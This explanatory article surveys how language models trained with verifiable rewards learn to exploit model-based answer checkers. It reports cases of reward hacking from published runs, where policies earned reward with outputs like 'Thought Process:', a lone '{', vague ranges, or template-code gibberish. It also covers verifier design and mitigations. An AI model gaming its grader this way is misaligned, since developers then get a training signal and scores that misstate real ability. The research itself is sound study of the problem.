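# How language models learn to exploit model-based answer checkers during reasoning training

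## Why language models are used to check answers in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, an automatic check compares each attempt with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and science questions. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering.

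A short program can check a plain numerical answer. But such a program fails to recognize many correct answers because they are written differently from the one in the answer key, so a second language model often makes the comparison instead. This second model also makes mistakes, and the model being trained can learn to exploit some of them.

### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each round, it writes several separate responses, called rollouts, to each problem. A verifier, which may be any program or model that decides whether a response is correct, compares each rollout with the reference answer and returns a reward, normally 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded rollouts more probable, and the next round starts with new problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement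 learning alone, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Each step therefore needed 512 verdicts, and the whole run of 10,400 steps needed more than five million, which is more than any team of people could supply.

DeepSeek's algorithm, which many later studies also use, is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

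$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts for the problem, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 rollouts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all 16 verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem in that step. The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing those probabilities, and an optional penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself.

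This formula uses only the verifier's verdict, so sound reasoning and nonsense earn the same advantage if the verifier accepts both. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and a mistake that is rare at first can become common.

### Where fixed rules fail

A rule-based verifier is a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules, such as string matching, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Developers tell the model being trained to put its answer in a set place, usually a box, so that the program can extract it reliably.

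Rule-based verifiers can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives an example in which the acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and the problem asks for β. The reference answer is π/4. The model under test answered 45°, which is the same angle, and the verifier marked it wrong. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al., 2025) reports similar cases in physics, including one where a rule rejected "4.9 N·m" because the answer key had "4.9 J".

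A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a correct response and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. On a fixed set of responses, its precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts. At a recall of 0.86, 14 of every 100 correct responses receive no reward.

Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of three widely used rule-based verifiers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected responses from models of different strengths, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. Two human annotators checked a sample of 1,000 labels and almost always agreed with GPT-4o. On responses from a strong open reasoning model, every verifier had precision of at least 0.99 on every set. Recall averaged 0.86 for the verifier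 in the VERL training library, which mostly matches strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the Qwen-Math and Hugging Face verifiers, which can parse mathematical notation. On Skywork-OR1, a harder set, the VERL verifier's recall was only 0.78. On general science questions, recall for the three verifiers was only 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47. The Hugging Face verifier also had lower recall on stronger models than on weaker ones, apparently because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule, so the problem grows as training improves a model.

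Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers because of ordinary software problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematical verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewrites, all mathematically identical to the reference answer. Better rules would fix some of these errors without a language model.

Rules are less suited to checking answers outside mathematics. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematical questions they examined from real exams had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share was 45.4% for questions from many subjects. Answer length is another obstacle, since their school mathematics answers averaged between 34 and 54 words, and it is hard to see what rules could match explanations that long. Reference answers in GSM8K and MATH, two standard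 benchmarks, average little more than one word.

### Handing the comparison to a language model

A model-based verifier, or LLM judge, is a language model that checks whether a response matches the reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally describes it as taking the question, the reference answer and either the extracted final answer or the full response, and returning 1 or 0. On the angle problem, a small distilled DeepSeek model multiplied 45 by π/180, obtained π/4 and returned 1, without anyone having to write a rule about degrees and radians.

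Huang and colleagues call a model-based verifier generative if it writes out its reasoning before giving a decision, and discriminative if it outputs only the decision. When Li and colleagues capped the output at eight tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), verifiers trained to reason first returned no valid judgements.

"Generative" and "discriminative" also have an older, slightly different sense. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) calls a model generative if it answers "Yes" or "No" by predicting the next token, with or without reasoning beforehand, and contrasts it with discriminative reward models. Su and colleagues call their verifier generative in this sense, although it outputs only a verdict and so is discriminative by Huang and colleagues' definition. How an off-the-shelf model is classified can also depend on how it is set up. Qwen2.5-Instruct models answered directly in Li and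 colleagues' tests, but Huang and colleagues ran models from the same family as generative verifiers.

A judge model that reasons before giving its verdict uses more computation, and on fixed sets of responses it may be little more accurate. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one test set and lowered it slightly on another, while the cost of judging the first set rose from $13.09 to $20.15.

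A hybrid verifier runs the rules first and calls the model only when the rules reject an answer. The rules' acceptances are final and nearly always right, and the model can accept correct answers that the rules missed. On DeepscaleR, a mathematical training set, Huang and colleagues added a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to the Hugging Face rules. Recall rose from 0.935 to 0.968, while precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986. But the design offers almost no protection against the model's false positives, because the rules reject nearly every wrong response and pass it to the model, whose acceptance is final.

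Language models accept wrong answers more often than rule-based verifiers do. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues on the MATH-500 benchmark, reported by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based verifier produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. This tendency varies by model. Li and colleagues found that models trained specifically for verification tend to be strict and reject valid variants of a correct answer, whereas general-purpose models accept more variants but also more wrong answers.

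### Random errors, systematic errors and reward hacking

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more for training than the error rate. Their central distinction, between random and systematic errors, comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira and colleagues (2026). Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. They are systematic if it depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

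A little algebra shows why random errors are comparatively mild. Let $r^*$ be the reward a response deserves and $\tilde r$ the reward the verifier gives. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If errors are random, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

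GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ (the false positive rate). This leaves the true signal multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false negative rate. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it again. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the factor is 0.7, so on average the policy still moves in the right direction, but with a weaker signal. The direction reverses only if the two rates sum to more than 1.

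Systematic errors do not average out in this way, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the property they depend on. The rejected 45° is a systematic false negative if the rules always fail to match degrees with radians. A policy could avoid that penalty by answering in radians, but it would still have to solve the problem. A systematic false positive is more dangerous because the policy can learn to earn reward without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi mention judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon. A feature like this, which makes a verifier accept a response whether or not it is correct, is a trigger.

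Training that goes this way is an example of reward hacking, in which the policy gets high reward by exploiting patterns that the reward system misjudges, without improving in the way the reward was meant to measure. The term doesn't imply that the policy intends to do this. A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to the risk of reward hacking because it counts random errors the same as errors the policy can trigger repeatedly. Egashira and colleagues found that different error patterns can delay learning, halt it or make performance collapse, and that aggregate measures of verifier quality predict these outcomes poorly.

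### From reward models to answer checkers

The worry about training against a learned judge is older than RLVR. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and then train the policy to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when that second stage goes on too long. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and they then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the curve

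$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two) and α and β are fitted constants. Proxies with more parameters gave higher gold scores, but the rise and fall remained. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy acted much like stopping early.

This is called overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. RLVR studies use the same pair of measurements. The verifier gives the training reward, and the oracle reward is a more trusted score of the same responses, which researchers use only for comparison, not for training.

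The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes checking answers with rules wherever possible because rules resist manipulation. For questions with free-form reference answers, a reward model judged whether the response matched, which makes it an early model-based verifier. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* ruled out neural reward models for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek said it had found such models "susceptible to reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes substantial computing resources and complicates the pipeline. The company did use preference-based reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

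It is debatable whether that warning applies to answer checking. A preference model has to judge a response's quality without a reference answer, while a verifier that has one only needs to decide whether two answers agree, which looks much easier. Su and colleagues supported this view by comparing the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o on the same responses. The models agreed closely (Cohen's kappa above 0.86, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But both models could be wrong about the same response, and ordinary responses include few of the odd outputs that a policy may learn to produce when trained against a verifier.

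Su and colleagues then built a 7-billion-parameter verifier for many subjects. They trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, then trained the smaller model to reproduce 160,000 of the judge's verdicts. The verifier reads only the final step of a response and answers yes or no, and its confidence can serve as a graded reward. As the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 problems, accuracy on multi-subject questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with this verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rule-based rewards. This result helps explain the appeal of model-based rewards. However, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also scored these tests, so a policy that exploited a flaw shared by the judge and the verifier would have appeared to improve.

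xVerify followed in April 2025. Chen and colleagues designed it for evaluating finished reasoning models rather than for training them, and researchers later put it to use as a source of reward. They fine-tuned 14 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on labelled responses from 15 language models. xVerify reads the whole response and outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". On the mathematical part of the test set, the version with 3 billion parameters was right 96.2% of the time, against 86.7% for Math-Verify, the Hugging Face rules.

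A month later, Ma and colleagues introduced general-verifier, a model they trained for their General-Reasoner project. It is a generative model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the extracted short answer, then writes out its reasoning and ends with true or false. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 2.0, which would have been too expensive to use as the judge throughout training. On 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct, general-verifier agreed 78.7% of the time and a rule-based verifier 22.2%. These figures are strong evidence that rules miss correct answers outside mathematics, though a model trained on Gemini's verdicts could be expected to agree with Gemini. They don't measure false positives, because the sample included only answers that Gemini had accepted.

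Other researchers were already trying to avoid model-based verifiers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists three drawbacks: they depend on a strong judge, take up memory during training and are susceptible to reward hacking. It proposes rewarding the policy directly for the probability it assigns to the reference answer. Huang and colleagues kept the verifiers and tested the risk of reward hacking by training policies against several of them, with GPT-4o providing an independent score.

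## Reports of training runs that went wrong unexpectedly

Several research groups ran into this problem by accident while training a model or building a benchmark. The policy began to produce wrong or empty responses that its checker accepted. Nobody had planted a flaw, so these accounts show that exploitation can arise on its own, and they record what it looks like. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people are more likely to publish a strange collapse than an uneventful run. They also provide little evidence about causes, since most describe a single run and don't repeat it with one setting changed.

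### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from the web. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times the size of the policy, and the training algorithm was REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. The policy went through the questions once and wrote four responses to each, so the judge gave about 120,000 verdicts.

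During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply, unlike in a run that did not collapse. The researchers then gave the policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. In 94.26% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:". Another 3% of responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were close variants of that sentence. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

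Ordinary solutions often begin with phrases like these, so to discover the exploit the policy probably only had to stop early now and then and receive a reward for it. Zhao and colleagues normalised the rewards, so if genuine attempts earned a reward 40% of the time, say, and a two-word response earned one 90% of the time, the two-word response would be well above average and training would keep making it more probable. The run also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model (a coefficient of 0.01), but this did not prevent the collapse.

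This judge agreed closely with humans on ordinary responses. Zhao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 500 responses from a related model and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Su and colleagues had also trained a policy against the same judge, and the verdicts they collected were good enough to train a smaller verifier. Training against this judge therefore does not always end in collapse, but a single run is not enough to determine which difference in data, settings or luck decided the outcome.

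It is also unclear from the run why the judge accepted an empty phrase. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. They based this hypothesis on later tests in which many other judges also accepted such phrases.

### Vague answers and unreadable ones

A policy can also exploit a judge by giving a vague statement in the form of an answer. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reasons about images as well as text. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pilot experiments in which the policy learned, after more than 500 training iterations, to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judge models gave these answers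 high rewards.

Unlike "Thought Process:", these responses are compatible with the reference answer. For example, if the reference is 7, "a number between 0 and 10" is true of it. A judge that checks only whether the response conflicts with the reference, rather than whether the two give the same answer, will accept them. Extracting the final answer before judging it is not enough to prevent this, since a policy can put a vague phrase in the final answer itself.

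Zhipu blamed a carelessly designed verifier and built separate checking logic for each kind of task, with tests written for its typical outputs. For general questions about images, the new system uses a hybrid verifier, which would still send a vague answer to a model. Protection against exploitation then depends on that model's instructions and how thoroughly the developers tested them.

In another case, the policy produced text that was hard to read. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents work in a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. Human annotators recorded the actions that solve each task, and a verifier compares the agent's actions with theirs. It checks only actions that change something, such as sending an email, and ignores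 those that look something up. Parameters such as an email's identifier must match exactly. For free text, a language model reads the task and decides whether the agent's text is equivalent to the annotator's.

Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. In these tasks, the agent answers a question about the phone's contents, and the verifier checks only the agent's final message to the user. The exact checks have little to compare in such a message, so the result depends almost entirely on the language model's judgment.

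As training went on, the agent filled its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. One task asked which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. The agent said it had counted the events, then gave a long series of nested template commands, with conditions and counters, that never named anyone. The judge accepted this answer. Froger and colleagues say that such strings "overwhelmed" the judge, which describes the effect but doesn't explain it.

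The researchers then added the same check of the message's style for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they give no acceptance rates before or after the change. The success is plausible because a message full of template code is easy to recognize once someone has seen it. The result is weaker evidence that such a check would stop exploits that look like normal prose.

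The finished verifier had precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.95 on 450 hand-labelled agent runs. A language model given all the actions and criteria at once had precision of only 0.53. But the labelled runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, not from a policy trained against this verifier. Froger and colleagues note a similar limitation of their automated tests, which alter correct solutions in known ways and catch only the errors that the designers anticipated.

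### A bonus for short reasoning

The Indian company Gnani.AI had a different failure while developing a model for English and eight Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental branch that the company trained against a judge of general helpfulness but did not release. The judge compares two responses and picks one as better without using a reference answer, so it is closer to a preference model than to the answer checkers in the other cases.

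The judge saw only the final responses, so its verdict did not depend directly on how long the policy reasoned, and reasoning length began to drift. The team added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Mean reasoning length then fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved.

The judge was only partly responsible for this. The policy stopped reasoning because the bonus rewarded it for doing so, and a simple program could have measured the length correctly every time. The judge failed to offset the bonus because its score did not fall when the reasoning disappeared.

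The team's other attempts support this reading. A reward for staying near a target length cut reasoning by 60% and lowered scores by more than 25 points on AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark. The team kept a design that penalizes only reasoning beyond a generous limit, which preserved the judge's score without pulling the policy toward an artificial length. The amount of reasoning depended heavily on the form of the length reward.

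Training against the judge also lowered some scores, which Raj and colleagues attribute to the judge's preferences. Scores rose by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on a test of academic knowledge, but fell by 24 to 38 points on questions that ask for a short phrase copied from a passage. The policy's answers still contained the correct phrase about as often as before. However, the policy had started putting the phrase in a full, conversational sentence, and the benchmark's scoring penalizes the extra words.

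Translation failures were more serious than wordy answers, which still contain the information. When asked to translate into English, the policy often just copied the original text, leaving the task undone, and the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

The judge is a more likely cause of the wordier answers, since a bonus for short hidden reasoning doesn't obviously explain them. The evidence is still indirect, because Raj and colleagues compare the model before and after this stage of training, and the reward also included terms for using a consistent script and avoiding repetition. A model can also lose a useful habit when trained without such a judge. The company's released model was trained on four kinds of automatically verifiable task, with no reward for answering in the requested language. On one set of questions in Indian languages, the share it answered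 in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

The team tried to anchor the judge-trained policy by mixing in problems with checkable answers. They planned for 70% of the training problems to use the judge and 30% to use verifiers for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The actual mixture was different because GRPO learns nothing from a problem whose 16 responses all receive the same verdict, and the system discards such groups. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, this happens with probability

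$$z(p) = p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

At $p = 0.95$, that is 44%. Many of the chosen problems were nearly always solved or nearly always missed, so the system discarded between 35% and 49% of the verifier groups. The judge had to rank responses against each other, so its groups always contained a difference and none were discarded. The effective mixture was about 80:20. Training was more than twice as slow as with the judge alone, and the team stopped after 30 steps. The attempt was therefore not a fair test of whether checkable answers can restrain a judge-trained policy.

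Distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, worked better. The team trained the damaged model to match the word-by-word probabilities of the model from before the judge training. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks and kept many of the gains, though some other abilities declined slightly. The lost abilities had evidently not disappeared, and distillation restored them without a new reward.

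### Accounts from other large training runs

The clearest sign in these cases is a reward that rises while real performance does not. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph in which the training reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The paper attributes this to a reward model for helpfulness. Like the Gnani judge, that model was not checking answers against a reference, so the graph is evidence about learned rewards in general.

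Zhipu's *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* also reports that damage from a weak checker can spread to tasks with a sound one. In the run it describes, a single policy trained on many kinds of problem together. The developers had carefully tuned the checker for science and mathematics, but not the checkers for two miscellaneous groups of questions about images. On single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs to gain reward without becoming more accurate. On multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the checker.

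After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing, and accuracy on three related benchmarks dropped sharply. Zhipu blames the verifier used for multi-image questions. This is plausible because all the tasks update the same weights. However, two verifiers were weak in the same run, so it is impossible to tell from the curves alone how much damage each one did.

In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance compares two model-based verifiers and describes replacing the first with the second, partly to make the checker harder to exploit. The first, Seed-Verifier, returns only yes or no. The second, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, reasons before it gives a verdict, and ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning alongside other mathematical tasks.

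Seed-Verifier and Seed-Thinking-Verifier were both over 98% accurate on training examples. On 456 examples that people had labelled, Seed-Verifier scored 82.7% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. The gap is large partly because ByteDance chose examples that Seed-Verifier could not handle reliably. For example, it sometimes accepted 524288 as equal to 2¹⁹ and sometimes rejected it. *Seed1.5-Thinking* says the new verifier also "significantly alleviates" reward hacking, but describes no run in which a policy exploited the old one. Its figures support the claim that the new verifier is more accurate on hard comparisons, but do not measure how much safer it is to train against.

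The Chinese company MiniMax found that improving a checker before training was often not enough. For questions whose correct answers can take many forms, it verified answers with a generative reward model that used a five-grade scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It also used generative reward models for open-ended tasks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that these models preferred longer responses regardless of the quality of the reasoning, which could teach the policy to pad its answers.

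MiniMax first varied the length and quality of the reward model's training examples, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changed its architecture. The company had evaluated these measures beforehand, but they often failed to prevent a bias toward longer responses during reinforcement learning. It then monitored training for responses that grew longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrated the reward model whenever this happened. It also limited the influence of extreme rewards. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't report how often the company had to recalibrate or give figures for how well it worked.

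## Training runs compared against an independent judge

Most of the accidental failures had no matching run with a different checker. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*, reports matching runs that used the same model and the same problems with several different checkers.

### How the experiments worked

The runs used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not been instruction-tuned. Each step used 1,024 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or 8,192 responses. The runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the verifier was the only part of the reward that discouraged the model from writing strange text.

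Huang and colleagues tested one verifier that used only the Hugging Face rules and four hybrids that added a language model to those rules. The first hybrid used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training for verification (the "untrained" verifier below). The second used R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues made by fine-tuning that model to check answers. The other two used Ma and colleagues' general-verifier and Chen and colleagues' xVerify-3B. All of these models except xVerify-3B were generative.

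To measure the oracle reward at each saved checkpoint, the researchers drew 1,000 problems from the training data, had the policy answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether the answers matched the references. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

The difference between the training reward and the oracle reward depends on both kinds of verifier error. If a share $p$ of the responses is correct, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the false positive and false negative rates, then

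$$\text{training reward} - \text{oracle reward} = (1-p)\,\rho^+ - p\,\rho^-$$

False positives widen the gap and false negatives narrow it, so the two can cancel out and leave a gap near zero. A large positive gap is easier to interpret. A gap of 0.2 means that at least 20% of all responses are wrong answers that earned a reward.

This assumes that GPT-4o's judgments are correct. They were compared with human annotators' only on ordinary answers, and if GPT-4o and the verifier both wrongly accepted an odd string, no gap would appear. Held-out accuracy is a second check, because Huang and colleagues graded their benchmarks with rules, which would almost never accept such a string. GPT-4o's mistakes could therefore hide some exploitation, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that opens as benchmark accuracy falls.

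### Final scores on three training sets

Huang and colleagues trained policies on two mathematical datasets, DeepScaleR and the harder Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers many subjects. The table gives the score of each run's best checkpoint, in percent. For the mathematical datasets, the score is an average over mathematics benchmarks. For WebInstruct-Verified, it is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The base model scored 36.4 on that test. A dash means no result was reported.

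| Verifier used in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules + general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding a language model to the rules could help or harm, depending on the model. The hybrid with general-verifier beat the rules on every set, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The fine-tuned verifier was slightly better than the rules on DeepScaleR, but 3.2 points worse on Skywork-OR1 and 5.5 points worse on GPQA-Diamond, where its best checkpoint scored no higher than the base model.

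Huang and colleagues think the successful hybrids made better use of the training data. An earlier model, SimpleRL-Zoo, averaged 54.5 after training with rules on about a tenth as many problems, which were also easier. The larger and harder DeepScaleR set therefore brought almost no improvement when only rules checked the answers. This fits the finding that rules miss more correct answers on harder problems, although the two projects may have differed in other ways.

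The individual differences are small for the size of the tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the 3.6-point lead of general-verifier over the rules amounts to seven questions. The mathematics average includes two small competition sets, AMC 2023 with 40 problems and AIME 2024 with 30. Huang and colleagues reduced the noise on AIME by averaging 32 attempts at each problem. They apparently ran each setting only once, which is understandable because a run took about three days on 32 H100 processors. But a single run cannot show how much the result would change with a different random seed.

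Taking the best checkpoint makes this worse, because it favours checkpoints that happened to do well and hides any later collapse. Such figures can also be unstable. In the paper's first version, the averages on DeepScaleR were 55.1 for the rules, 58.3 for the untrained verifier, 58.1 for the fine-tuned one and 57.8 for general-verifier. The fine-tuned verifier's score there is 2.5 points higher than in the table above, a larger difference than the current gap between the rules and the best hybrid. Part of its high average came from AMC, where it scored 77.5 and the other two hybrids scored 70.0. That difference of three problems raised its six-benchmark average by 1.25 points relative to theirs.

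The grading of the benchmarks also affects the comparison, since rules can miss correct answers in testing as well as in training. In the first version, Huang and colleagues graded the same benchmarks again with GPT-4o. The score of the policy trained with rules alone rose from 55.1 to 58.4, and that of the policy trained with the hybrid, which used the untrained verifier, rose from 58.3 to 60.4. The hybrid's advantage therefore shrank from 3.2 points to 2.0. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, the rules-trained policy scored lower than the hybrid-trained one under rule-based grading (37.5 against 41.2) but higher under GPT-4o (53.3 against 50.0). A sound hybrid still helped overall when GPT-4o did the grading, but part of its apparent benefit came from the rule-based grading.

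### What happened with the fine-tuned verifier

On DeepScaleR, the run with the fine-tuned verifier showed no sign of a problem for about 450 steps. Then the training reward rose suddenly without a matching rise in the oracle reward. Benchmark accuracy dropped, and training eventually collapsed. On the same data, the rewards from the rules, the untrained verifier and general-verifier stayed close to the oracle reward. A team that stopped training at step 400 would have had no reason to suspect the fine-tuned verifier, even though it had already judged or helped to judge more than three million responses.

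The onset came earlier on the other sets, at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. On WebInstruct-Verified the gap reached about 0.2, so at least one response in five was wrong and still earned a reward. The earlier the onset, the worse the verifier's final result was compared with the rules. This is expected if the policy improved normally until it began exploiting the verifier, since an earlier onset left less time to improve.

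It is less certain why the onset varied. Rules recognize fewer correct answers on Skywork-OR1 than on DeepScaleR, and far fewer on general science questions, so the language model verifier probably decided a larger share of the rewards on those sets. If the problems were also harder for the policy, it produced more wrong answers and had more chances to hit on one the verifier would accept. Huang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the verifier only on problems from DeepScaleR, so the other sets were less like its training data. All three explanations predict the observed order, and one run on each set isn't enough to choose between them.

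All these onsets also come from a policy of one size. A larger policy might discover an exploit sooner because it can produce a wider range of outputs. But it might also solve more problems correctly, in which case exploiting the checker would add less reward.

In most of the exploits, the policy's whole answer was either a single character, such as "{", or a long string of random letters and symbols. Neither resembles an attempt at the problem, and a person would reject both at a glance.

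The verifier's written reasoning suggests why it accepted them. One problem asked for the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, for which the reference answer is 0.3. The policy answered "{". The verifier interpreted this as a set containing 0.3, reasoned that a set with one member is equivalent to that member, and accepted the answer. It had taken 0.3 from the reference answer, since the policy never wrote it.

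In the second example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy gave several lines of gibberish. The verifier began its reasoning by copying out the gibberish, then stopped without comparing the two answers and declared them mathematically equivalent. It gave no argument for this verdict and seems to have defaulted to "equivalent", though one transcript isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

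Answers such as "{" contain even less than the "Thought Process:" responses that Zhao and colleagues found. The hybrid checker's rules correctly rejected "{", but the checker then passed it to the model, which accepted it.

### Why better test scores did not help

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the verifier to stop it from overthinking. When used without rules, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model often made mistakes on simple comparisons and recognized only 77% of the correct answers on DeepScaleR.

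To make the training data, the researchers took 1,000 DeepScaleR problems and collected eight responses to each from a much stronger model with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled each response as matching the reference answer or not. The small model then wrote several judgements of each response, and the researchers kept those that agreed with GPT-4o and removed duplicates. They trained the small model on the remaining 20,000 or so examples for three passes. This method is called rejection fine-tuning because the model learns from its own outputs after the wrong ones are rejected.

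The new verifier did better on a fixed test containing only answers that the Hugging Face rules had rejected, which are the ones a hybrid verifier sends to its model. Averaged over four mathematical sets, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

These figures look like an improvement on both kinds of error, but the higher precision mostly reflects the higher recall. If a share $b$ of the test answers is correct, precision $P$ and recall $R$ imply a false positive rate of

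$$\rho^+ = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

Random guessing had a precision of 0.17 on this test, so about 17% of the answers were correct. With that value, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 4.7% for both the untrained and the fine-tuned verifier. These rates are approximate because the published figures are averages over four sets. Fine-tuning taught the verifier to accept more correct answers, but did not make it noticeably better at rejecting wrong ones, which is the ability that protects against exploitation.

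The improvement also shrank once the rules were back in place. On DeepScaleR, fine-tuning raised the complete hybrid's recall from 0.968 to 0.973 and lowered its precision from 0.986 to 0.983. The rules already handled many of the simple comparisons that the small model had been getting wrong.

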